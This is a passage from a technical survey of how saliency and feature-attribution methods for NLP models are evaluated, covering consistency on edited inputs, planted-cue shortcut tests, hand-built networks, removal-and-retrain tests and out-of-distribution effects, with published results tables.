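| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 0.797 | 0.448 | 0.768 | 0.499 |
| Transformer | Gradient | 0.723 | 0.367 | 0.781 | 0.545 |
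| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.895 | 0.604 | 0.994 | 0.775 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.849 | 0.521 | 0.806 | 0.542 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the Transformer, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78, and integrated gradients was the most consistent for the LSTM. The QRNN's explanations were much less stable. With SmoothGrad, they hardly correlated from one sentence to the next, even though the method worked well on the Transformer.

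An explanation can be plausible or consistent without being both. With SmoothGrad, the QRNN's explanations rank the two nouns correctly in both "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because" and "The sister examined the groom for injuries because", but the scores of the other words change between the two sentences. With the plain gradient, the explanations for a similar pair of sentences are much alike, but they don't fit the feminine answer they are supposed to explain.

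Ding and Koehn conclude that explanations are trustworthy only when they do well on both tests. This cautious rule would also reject a faithful explanation of a model that uses an odd cue, and they may have found such a case. After "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that isn't the subject. That noun must be "recovery". The methods may all be wrong, or the model may have used "recovery" to choose the verb form.

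High consistency alone is also easy to achieve. Scoring each word by its position in the sentence would give a perfect correlation on these templates without using the model.

Some of the correlations may be low because the model changed its answer, in which case a faithful explanation might have to change too. Ding and Koehn report separate results for the two possible answers, and for gender the plain gradient's two results are identical to three decimals on all three models. That would be unlikely if the results came from different sentences. It would be expected if they explained both answers on the same sentences, since with only two answers the gradient for one is the negative of the gradient for the other. If so, the averages probably include pairs for which the model changed its answer.

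### Comparing a model with its smaller copy

Ding and Koehn used the same correlation for their other test, which compares each model's explanations with those of a smaller copy. For the Transformer, which went from 16 layers to 4, SmoothGrad's correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69. The LSTM and the QRNN each lost only one layer, but no method got above 0.55 for the LSTM or 0.39 for the QRNN.

This test assumes that the copy makes the same predictions as the original, but the copies were noticeably worse language models. The Transformer's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.0 to 24.9. Some of the difference between the explanations may therefore reflect a real difference between the models.

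The copies' explanations were often better. With integrated gradients, the QRNN's plausibility on number rose from 0.797 to 0.981, and its consistency across edited inputs rose from 0.448 to 0.733. Ding and Koehn then varied the Transformer's size and shape to look for a pattern, but found mostly noise. They advise testing a saliency method on the exact model one wants to explain, which seems right given how much difference a single layer made.

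### Results on handwritten edits

The 2022 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares integrated gradients, attention and LIME on an LSTM and two sizes of RoBERTa. For RoBERTa on the two classification tasks, a token's attention score is the last-layer attention weight it receives from the position used to predict the class. The researchers didn't apply LIME to reading comprehension because LIME works only for classification.

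They measure plausibility with token-F1. It combines the share of the model rationale that annotators marked with the share of the annotators' marks that the model rationale contains. These are the English results as percentages, with token-F1 first and MAP second:

| Model and method | Sentiment | Similarity | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 36.9 / 67.2 | 54.1 / 69.0 | 40.7 / 72.3 |
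| RoBERTa-base, integrated gradients | 37.4 / 64.1 | 52.9 / 65.3 | 42.1 / 66.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, integrated gradients | 35.0 / 40.6 | 52.7 / 49.7 | 18.0 / 18.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 36.6 / 67.8 | 49.6 / 76.0 | 19.9 / 88.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, attention | 33.2 / 69.2 | 66.5 / 73.6 | 22.6 / 55.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, attention | 23.3 / 75.9 | 56.8 / 75.4 | 26.6 / 76.0 |
| LSTM, LIME | 36.6 / 63.2 | 54.5 / 60.0 | – |
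| RoBERTa-base, LIME | 41.5 / 61.0 | 58.7 / 70.5 | – |
| RoBERTa-large, LIME | 41.4 / 62.9 | 61.2 / 71.8 | – |

Attention has the highest MAP in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does better on faithfulness, though removal scores for the same explanations often conflict with this. In the Chinese results, attention comes first in only four of nine combinations, and integrated gradients scores higher on reading comprehension with all three models.

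Attention's explanations were often stable but not plausible. On English sentiment, RoBERTa-large with attention has the highest MAP and the lowest token-F1. The most extreme case is the LSTM on Chinese reading comprehension, where attention got a MAP of 79.6 and a token-F1 of 2.7. The top-ranked words stayed nearly the same after the edit, and annotators had marked almost none of them. MAP would be high whether the model relied on those words or attention favours certain words or positions whatever the question is.

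Some of the plausibility scores are close to chance. In English similarity, both the human and the model rationales cover about half the text, so randomly chosen tokens would get a token-F1 of about 50. Integrated gradients scored between 52.7 and 54.1.

Chance also distorts comparisons between tasks. With RoBERTa-large, integrated gradients have a consistency score of 49.7 on similarity and 40.6 on sentiment. Assuming top-k lists, chance is about 25 on similarity and 10 on sentiment, so on both tasks the method covers about a third of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

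Integrated gradients gave less consistent explanations on RoBERTa-large than on RoBERTa-base. Their MAP fell from 64.1 to 40.6 on sentiment, from 65.3 to 49.7 on similarity and from 66.9 to 18.0 on reading comprehension. It also fell on all three Chinese tasks, though by less. Attention was more consistent on the larger model in English but less consistent in Chinese.

*DuTrust* had reported an early version of these results. On its Chinese sentiment pairs, attention scored a MAP of at least 60.7 on every model, while integrated gradients scored 59.6 on an LSTM and 36.4 or less on three pretrained models. Wang and colleagues suspected that more complex models are more sensitive to edits and therefore less faithful. But many of those edits are unsuitable for a consistency test, so a low MAP on these pairs is weak evidence about faithfulness.

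### Results on masked words

Shen and colleagues compared attention and integrated gradients on models that fill in a hidden word. They tested four models in each language on five abilities, and attention had the higher MAP in all 40 comparisons. On English grammar with BERT-base, attention scored 0.91 and integrated gradients scored 0.73. They explain the difference by saying that interactions between words matter more when a model has to predict a word from its context. That may be right, but attention would also score higher if it were merely less sensitive to what the words mean.

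Attention's lead over integrated gradients is smaller when measured by correlation than by MAP. For BERT-base on Chinese grammar, on the pairs for which Shen and colleagues could compute both measures, attention had a MAP of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.93, while integrated gradients had 0.74 and 0.88. This may be because many of the changes under integrated gradients were among tokens with similar scores, which affect the order of the tokens more than the pattern of scores. Leaving out the pairs without a significant correlation probably also narrows the gap.

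Integrated gradients again did worse on larger models. Their MAP on English grammar fell from 0.73 on BERT-base to 0.42 on BERT-large, and MAP fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across the three model families that came in two sizes. With the six falls in the other benchmark, the pattern is fairly consistent. The larger models may really change their reasons more often after an edit, or the method may need more than the 100 steps that Shen and colleagues used to approximate the path from the baseline to the input. If 100 steps were too few, the scores might not add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, which could be checked. But too few steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues used 300 and saw the same decline.

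The type of edit mattered too. These are the MAPs for RoBERTa-base with attention:

| Ability | English: dispensable words | English: important words | English: syntax | Chinese: dispensable words | Chinese: important words | Chinese: syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.913 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 0.906 | 0.834 | 0.810 |
| Semantics | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.644 | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.700 |
| Knowledge | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.512 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.648 |
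| Reasoning | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.663 |
| Computation | 0.921 | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.833 |

Changing the syntax gave the lowest MAP for all five abilities in Chinese and for three of the five in English. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models are less robust to such edits. In Chinese, accuracy dropped after these edits, which suggests many of the model's reasons had changed. But in English, accuracy on semantics rose slightly, from 63.2% to 64.6%, while the MAP was only 0.644. Either the model reached similar accuracy for different reasons, or its attention depends on the position of words in the sentence.

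Replacing important words usually gave a somewhat lower MAP than changing dispensable ones. Some of that difference arises because MAP never counts a replacement word as a match, but the published averages don't show how much of it does.

### Later tests on larger models

These results all date from 2022 or earlier and come from models with a few hundred million parameters at most. It would be useful to know whether integrated gradients keep getting less consistent as models grow, but recent work on larger models mostly uses removal tests. Walker and Ewetz, for example, delete sentences from the prompt. *Noiser* (2025), which presents a saliency method for large language models, measures faithfulness as the sum of the soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency scores. EvalxNLP, a toolkit by Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) for comparing explanations of text classifiers, includes token-F1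 for plausibility, but its built-in faithfulness metrics don't include MAP or any other score for consistency across edited inputs.

One reason is probably that a consistency test needs pairs that somebody has edited and checked, while a removal test can use any text. Chatbots are also harder to test for consistency, because a small edit to the prompt may change the wording of a long answer. The two explanations would then be about different outputs, and neither correlation nor MAP accounts for that.

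## Training the model on a planted cue so that the right explanation is known

A low consistency score is ambiguous because nobody knows what the model relied on before or after the edit. Planted-cue tests avoid this problem by training the model to rely on a known cue.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary data cannot directly test a saliency method. They imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The detector may learn to rely on the stamp. If a saliency method highlights only tissue, the developer can't tell whether the detector ignores the stamp or the method missed it.

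### Building a model with a known reason

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for text classifiers:

1. *Choose a cue.* The simplest is a pair of new tokens that never occur in the original data, one meaning "negative" and the other "positive".
2. *Plant it.* Copy some of the training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token, whatever the text says. The copies make the training data 20% larger, and the original texts keep their labels.
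3. *Train two models*, one on the mixed data and one on the original data alone.
4. *Check that the first model depends on the cue.* Both models label new texts that all contain a cue.
5. *Run the saliency method* on these texts and see where the cue ranks.

In step 4, the label doesn't depend on what the review says, so a model that ignores the cue should get about half of the texts right. The models trained on the original data got 50%, while those trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% with every cue and dataset. The mixed-data models' accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so they still worked as normal classifiers.

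An even more direct check is to compare the model's predictions on the same held-out text with and without the cue. If adding "zorp" changes the prediction to negative for nearly every positive review, as it should in the running example, the cue overrides the rest of the text. "Superb" may still lower the model's confidence in "negative", so it is fair to require an explanation to rank "zorp" first, but not to give every other word a score of zero.

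Unlike the fragments in a removal test, these inputs are familiar to the model, because it saw many texts with the cue during training.

### Scoring the method

Bastings and colleagues use two scores. Let $D$ be the set of test texts, $C(x)$ the cue tokens in text $x$, and $k$ the number of cue tokens per text. Precision is the share of cue tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens:

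$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{k|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left|\text{top}_k(x) \cap C(x)\right|$$

The mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the cue tokens. Suppose the cue has two tokens and there are four test reviews:

| Review | Ranks of the cue tokens | Cue tokens in the top 2 | Depth needed to find both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 9 | 1 | 9 |
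| C | 2 and 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, and the mean rank is 18/4 = 4.5, where 2 would be perfect. Random scores would give a precision of 0.10 and a mean rank of 14 for reviews of 20 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues instead measure what share of the total score falls on a set of features $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. If $F$ contains everything the model uses, the result should be close to 100%. This is a much stricter requirement. If "zorp" gets 0.6 and the nine other words in the running example get 0.1 each, precision is perfect but Attr% is only 0.6/1.5 = 40%. That would be a fair criticism only if the other words really had no influence.

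### Single words, words in context and ordered pairs

Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of cue. A single token can determine the label by itself. A token in context determines it only if another special token is also present. With an ordered pair, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. In a blog post, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original positive label. Some ordinary training texts contained one special token without its partner, so the model had to learn the whole rule.

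These are the precision results on short film-review snippets. Integrated gradients used a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
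| LSTM | Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Gradient size is almost perfect on BERT, where its lowest precision across the three datasets was 0.87. On the LSTM, it usually finds only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information skip layers.

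The ranking of saliency methods also depends on the cue, even when the model stays the same. On the LSTM, integrated gradients rank first and gradient times input third when the cue is a token in context, but these positions are reversed when the cue is an ordered pair. Gradient times input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but its precision was 0.35 for a token in context in full-length film reviews.

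Some of the failures seem to come from the sign of the score. On full-length reviews with BERT, gradient times input ranked the single-token cue first 59% of the time, but the cue's mean rank was 106. Its average rank in the other 41% of reviews must therefore have been about 257, which is near the bottom of a typical review in this dataset. By the same calculation, the missed tokens also ranked near the bottom in the other two datasets. The method probably gave the cue a large negative score in these cases, and sorting by absolute value might have found it.

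Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. On BERT with the ordered pair, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding tokens. LIME's precision on ordered pairs in full-length reviews rose from 0.44 to 0.70 when it used 1,000 altered copies of the text instead of 100. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

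One or two conspicuous tokens may be much easier to find than the evidence in an ordinary review, which can be spread over many words that each matter a little. The drop from single tokens to pairs supports this objection, and Bastings and colleagues agree that a single-token test is insufficient. They reply that they want to know which methods help developers find faults, and that real classifiers learn such short cues. One example is a rating such as "3 out of 10", which depends on both context and order, since "3" alone means nothing. They also intend researchers to repeat the test with whatever kind of cue they suspect.

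The planted-cue test is a good way to reject methods, because if a method misses a token that determines the answer by itself, there is little reason to trust it on subtler evidence. The test is less useful for showing that a method is reliable. On snippets like these, Yin and colleagues found that LIME had a much better comprehensiveness score than gradient size on BERT, whereas gradient size ranked first on the planted cues. So the best method for finding a planted cue may not be the best one for explaining ordinary predictions.

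### Making the rest of the input useless

Adding a cue that predicts the label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, because the model may do just as well without it. Zhou and colleagues found this fault in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, which treated the background as the model's reason. When they trained a model on the same images, it was accurate from either the animal or the background alone. They make a similar criticism of Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, where a foreground object that goes with the label is supposed to score highly even though a model could rely on the background.

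Their solution is to scramble the labels before adding the cue. With two classes, each example keeps its label with probability $r$ and gets the other one otherwise. A model that ignores the cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 50%. A classifier that gets 97% of 1,000 test reviews right must therefore be using the cue.

A model can also base its prediction on the absence of a cue. If every negative review contained "zorp" and no positive one did, the model could label a review positive because "zorp" was absent, leaving no token for a saliency method to mark. Zhou and colleagues avoided this in text by changing words in both classes. They assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones.

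An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy on these reviews, so nearly all the attention should have been on articles. But articles got only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they averaged 10.3%. Each position already mixes in information from its neighbours, so the model may have detected the articles through the words around them. That would explain the accuracy, but the highlights would still mislead a reader.

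They then split each review in half, so that the articles in one half matched the label and those in the other half were random. When the informative articles came first, they got 15.9% of the attention, compared with 5.9% for the random ones, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 points. When the informative articles came second, they got 12.0% and the random ones 12.6%.

Models in which one network selects a rationale and a second predicts the label from it did much better. In all but one case, they selected the articles almost perfectly when every article was informative. With the split reviews, they still selected almost only articles, but some came from the random half. The second network must have received some informative words to be accurate, but its accuracy doesn't guarantee that every word it received mattered.

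The image results were also disappointing. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with random labels. They marked one class by blurring the images, changing their brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They tested five saliency methods on the 70% of classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy. The best method was SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. SHAP put 69% of its total score inside the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image. It was better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although explanations are most useful for artefacts that people would otherwise overlook.

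Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers train a model on a known feature and check that their method finds it before they use the method on the real model. The mixed data of Bastings and colleagues seem more suitable for this than fully random labels, because the model still has to learn the real task. However, they give a weaker guarantee that the other words don't matter.

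### Hybrid documents and hand-built networks

Researchers had earlier tested explanations against known answers without planting a cue in the training data. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, joined ten random sentences from different documents and had an ordinary classifier label the result. If it chose "electronics", the highest-scored word should come from a sentence from an electronics post.

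On newsgroup posts with 20 topics, a randomly chosen word passed about 20% of the time. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that samples short stretches of text, passed 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the network. Gradient size passed 25% to 79% of the time, and it did no better than chance on restaurant and business reviews with only two labels. This fits with gradient size's poor results on the LSTM above, since none of these networks was a Transformer like BERT.

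The right answer here is only probable because a positive review can contain a negative sentence, so Poerner and colleagues trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute scores. Even the comparisons depended on the task. When the model had to predict whether a verb was singular or plural, LIMSSE ranked the subject first only 62% to 67% of the time, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, did so 86% to 91% of the time. LIMSSE samples at most six words at once, so it can miss a link between distant words. In a related test for models that generate text, Pramanik and colleagues measure whether the saliency scores fall on the relevant part of a specially built passage.

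In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small networks by hand to remove any doubt about what they compute. Two of them detect whether a string of letters contains certain pairs, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One does this by counting letters and the other by keeping track of a state. They always give the same answer, but the five attribution methods Hao tested gave very different scores for the two.

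Hao then repeatedly removed the highest-scored letter until none of the pairs remained. The best possible ranking would remove 42.7% of the string on average. Integrated gradients removed 47.5% for the counting network but 94.9% for the state-tracking network, where random scores removed 96.1%. Nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network uses, so Hao argues that nobody can tell whether a given method suits it.

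Some scores are open to debate even when the network is completely understood. In "aacb", either "a" can form a pair with the "b". Hao expects both to get a nonzero score, but a method that removes one at a time gives each a score of zero in the counting network, as with "superb" and "moving" earlier. A single planted token avoids this problem because the input contains no second copy of the evidence.

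*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a set of "unit tests", the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. Most use hand-built networks and tables of numbers, but one inserts a trigger into text for a large language model and measures what share of the total score falls on the trigger. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements a method. Known answers are useful for finding such discrepancies, even if they provide little evidence about natural text.

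### More natural cues and newer models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier tests for using only extreme cues. They put actors' names into film reviews, with a "good" actor appearing only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 on them. The names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews. On positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84.1% with the original actor to 54.3% with the "bad" actor. On negative ones, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "good" actor.

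When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and 20% of those reviews had the opposite label.

A weaker cue is more realistic, but it makes the right explanation less certain. The "bad" actor left most predictions unchanged, so the name is not necessarily the most important word in each review. Eshuijs and colleagues so compare a method's scores for the planted name with its scores for a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. It had also done so on BERT with artificial tokens in short snippets, which is some evidence that results transfer from artificial tokens to more natural ones.

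Their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, computes token scores from the attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that push the model toward a label. It separated the names about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another. They designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names, which gave it an advantage, but it was also better than LIME at finding ratings such as "4/10", which nobody had planted.

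GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. Some recent work on larger models puts the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds hints such as "The answer is B" to exam questions for Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters. It records whether each hint changes the answer and uses these records to test the explanations the models write. The same questions could test saliency methods, because when a hint changes the answer, the words in the hint should score highly. When the answer stays the same, the right scores are less clear, since the hint may have matched the answer the model would have chosen anyway.

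Researchers still plant cues when training image models. *Learn to Rank* (2026) adds a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. The explanation at first highlights ordinary features of the sunglasses, then shifts to the circle as the method adapts to the retrained model.

Known answers can also test faithfulness scores. Diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras used to compare removal scores, assumes that a saliency method's explanation is better than a random one. For written explanations, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces this assumption by editing the facts stored in a model. If one edited copy of a model associates a subject with Berlin and another associates it with London, an explanation that cites London is unfaithful to the Berlin copy, and a good metric should score it lower than one that cites Berlin.

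## Whether a drop in confidence shows lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

A model trained on a planted cue has seen many texts like the ones in its test, but a model in a removal test usually has not. In the running example, deleting "superb" leaves "the plot is thin but the acting is" and lowers the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.92 to 0.55. The classifier may have lost its main evidence, or it may have responded oddly to a review that stops mid-sentence. Such a review is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the training data, so training did little to shape the model's response to it. The comprehensiveness score is 0.37 in either case.

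Researchers have tried retraining the model after removing the words, and training it beforehand on texts with gaps. The main objection to both methods is that they produce a different model.

### High confidence in nonsense

A model's confidence can also stay high on an unfamiliar input when it should fall. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by repeatedly deleting the word that seemed least important, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They estimated importance from gradients, a quick approximation to leave-one-out, and tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest text that kept the prediction unchanged.

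A reading-comprehension model was given a passage saying that Nikola Tesla spent money from an investor, Astor, on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", its confidence in the same answer rose to 0.91. By ERASER's formula, where lower scores are better, "did" has a sufficiency score of −0.13, while the full question would score zero.

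Shortening left an average of only 2.3 words of the question in reading comprehension, and 1.5 words of the sentence that was shortened in SNLI. People's reading-comprehension score fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones.

Feng and colleagues attribute the model's predictions on shortened, nonsensical texts to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being confident in the right answer on real texts, but never for being unsure about nonsense. However, when the researchers gave 150 shortened SNLI texts to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time, so some of these predictions probably come from patterns in the data that both models had learned.

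The fault also sometimes lies with the model rather than the saliency method. One passage describes where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient gave "Broncos" the lowest score of any word, and deleting it hardly changed the model's confidence, although a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues point out that the low score is correct, because the model wasn't using the team's name. In another question, deleting one seemingly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Scores for a shortened text may therefore be a poor guide to the original.

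Their remedy was to train the model to be unsure about such fragments. They fine-tuned it to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer on an ordinary text, $\tilde{x}$ is a shortened text, $H$ is entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed almost the same. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement.

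### Retraining after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They designed it for images:

1. Train a classifier and run the saliency method on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored share of the pixels with an average colour.
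3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for several shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The new classifier was trained on many images with missing pixels, so these images are no longer unfamiliar. If the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than with random removal.

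The case for retraining is strong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier was 76.68% accurate on unaltered images and 0.5% accurate with 90% of the pixels randomly removed. A classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original classifier could not use it.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

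In ROAR tests on real images, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third gradient method did no better than random removal, and often did worse. All three had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. Two methods that average many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal.

But the accuracy is measured on a retrained classifier, while the saliency scores came from the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original classifier too. Conclusions about the original classifier are less safe when accuracy does not fall. Suppose a film classifier relies only on adjectives, and a saliency method correctly marks them. A new classifier trained without the adjectives might learn to use star ratings instead and be just as accurate,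 so the method would fail the test even though its explanation was correct.

ROAR also needs explanations for the whole dataset to produce a single score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR concerns the variables that matter to a model's accuracy, not those that matter to a specific prediction. It therefore can't test whether "superb" is the right explanation of the prediction for one review.

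A newer objection is that a saliency map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from a theorem known as the data processing inequality:

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $A$ is the saliency map, $\tilde{A}$ is a processed version of that map, and $Z$ is the model and the saliency method. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Blurring a map without using the model therefore can't add information about the model. Yet blurring lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

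The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason. On bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained classifier 71.0% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it 28.2% accurate, though neither choice depends on a model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of their maps. The bias may be weaker in text, where neighbouring words share less information than neighbouring pixels do, but Song and colleagues experimented only on images.

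### Retraining on text

Text can repeat the same evidence in different words. If a saliency method marks "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it." and that word is masked, a retrained classifier can still use "liked". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore run the saliency method again after each round of masking and retraining in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should mark "liked", which is masked in the next round. On long hospital records about diabetes, gradients did better than random masking only in this recursive version of ROAR (remove and retrain).

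They summarise the result as the area between two accuracy curves, one for random masking and one for masking by saliency score. They divide it by the largest area they consider possible, which a method would reach if accuracy fell at once to its level on fully masked text. With equal steps between the masking levels, the score is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i} (\Delta p_i + \Delta p_{i+1})}{\sum_{i} (\Delta b_i + \Delta b_{i+1})}$$

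where $\Delta p_i$ is how far the method's accuracy lies below random masking at step $i$, and $\Delta b_i$ is how far random masking lies above the accuracy on fully masked text. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 with 0%, 50% and 100% of tokens masked, while a saliency method gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The score is then 0.4/1.0, or 40%. Random masking scores zero.

These are some of the results, in percent. The last dataset, bAbI-3, consists of artificial stories with questions.

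| Dataset | Method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gradient size | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Film reviews | Gradient size | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Film reviews | Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| bAbI-3 | Gradient size | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| bAbI-3 | Integrated gradients | 25.9 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the LSTM and better than plain gradients for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general and that developers have to test each combination of task and model. Bastings and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their planted-cue tests.

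Retraining on masked inputs can also leak the label. If a method marks "bad" in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews but leaves it in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look worse than it is but never better.

Repeating the procedure does not solve the problem of the changed model, and arguably makes it worse, because the later scores come from classifiers trained only on heavily masked text. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test applies to a model architecture, not to one trained model.

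### Why the random seed matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the usual statement of the problem. They argue that for a single trained model, a fall in confidence has an unambiguous cause, which is the replacement of words in the input. The question of what the model would have done if the fragment had been familiar is about another model, trained on different data.

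This seems right, and it means that a removal score accurately describes how the model reacts to the edit. Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to show how the model has *learned* to treat words as evidence. They borrow Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. On an unfamiliar input, the output depends heavily on factors other than the data, including the random seed (which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples) and the model prior (the tendencies the model's design gives it before it learns the task).

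Their clearest example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with the mask symbol and records the change. Every explanation then compares the word with the output for a lone mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two training runs differ only in their seed (the numbers are invented):

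| Training run | Confidence for "superb" | Confidence for the mask symbol | Score for "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Both runs learned the same thing about "superb", but its score is nine times as high in run A, entirely because of an output that the data never influenced.

The same argument applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which also depend on outputs for texts with gaps. In a real review, however, most of the remaining words are familiar, so the data still have some influence on the output. The 81.3% agreement that Feng and colleagues found between two models also suggests this. The example therefore shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is for ordinary text.

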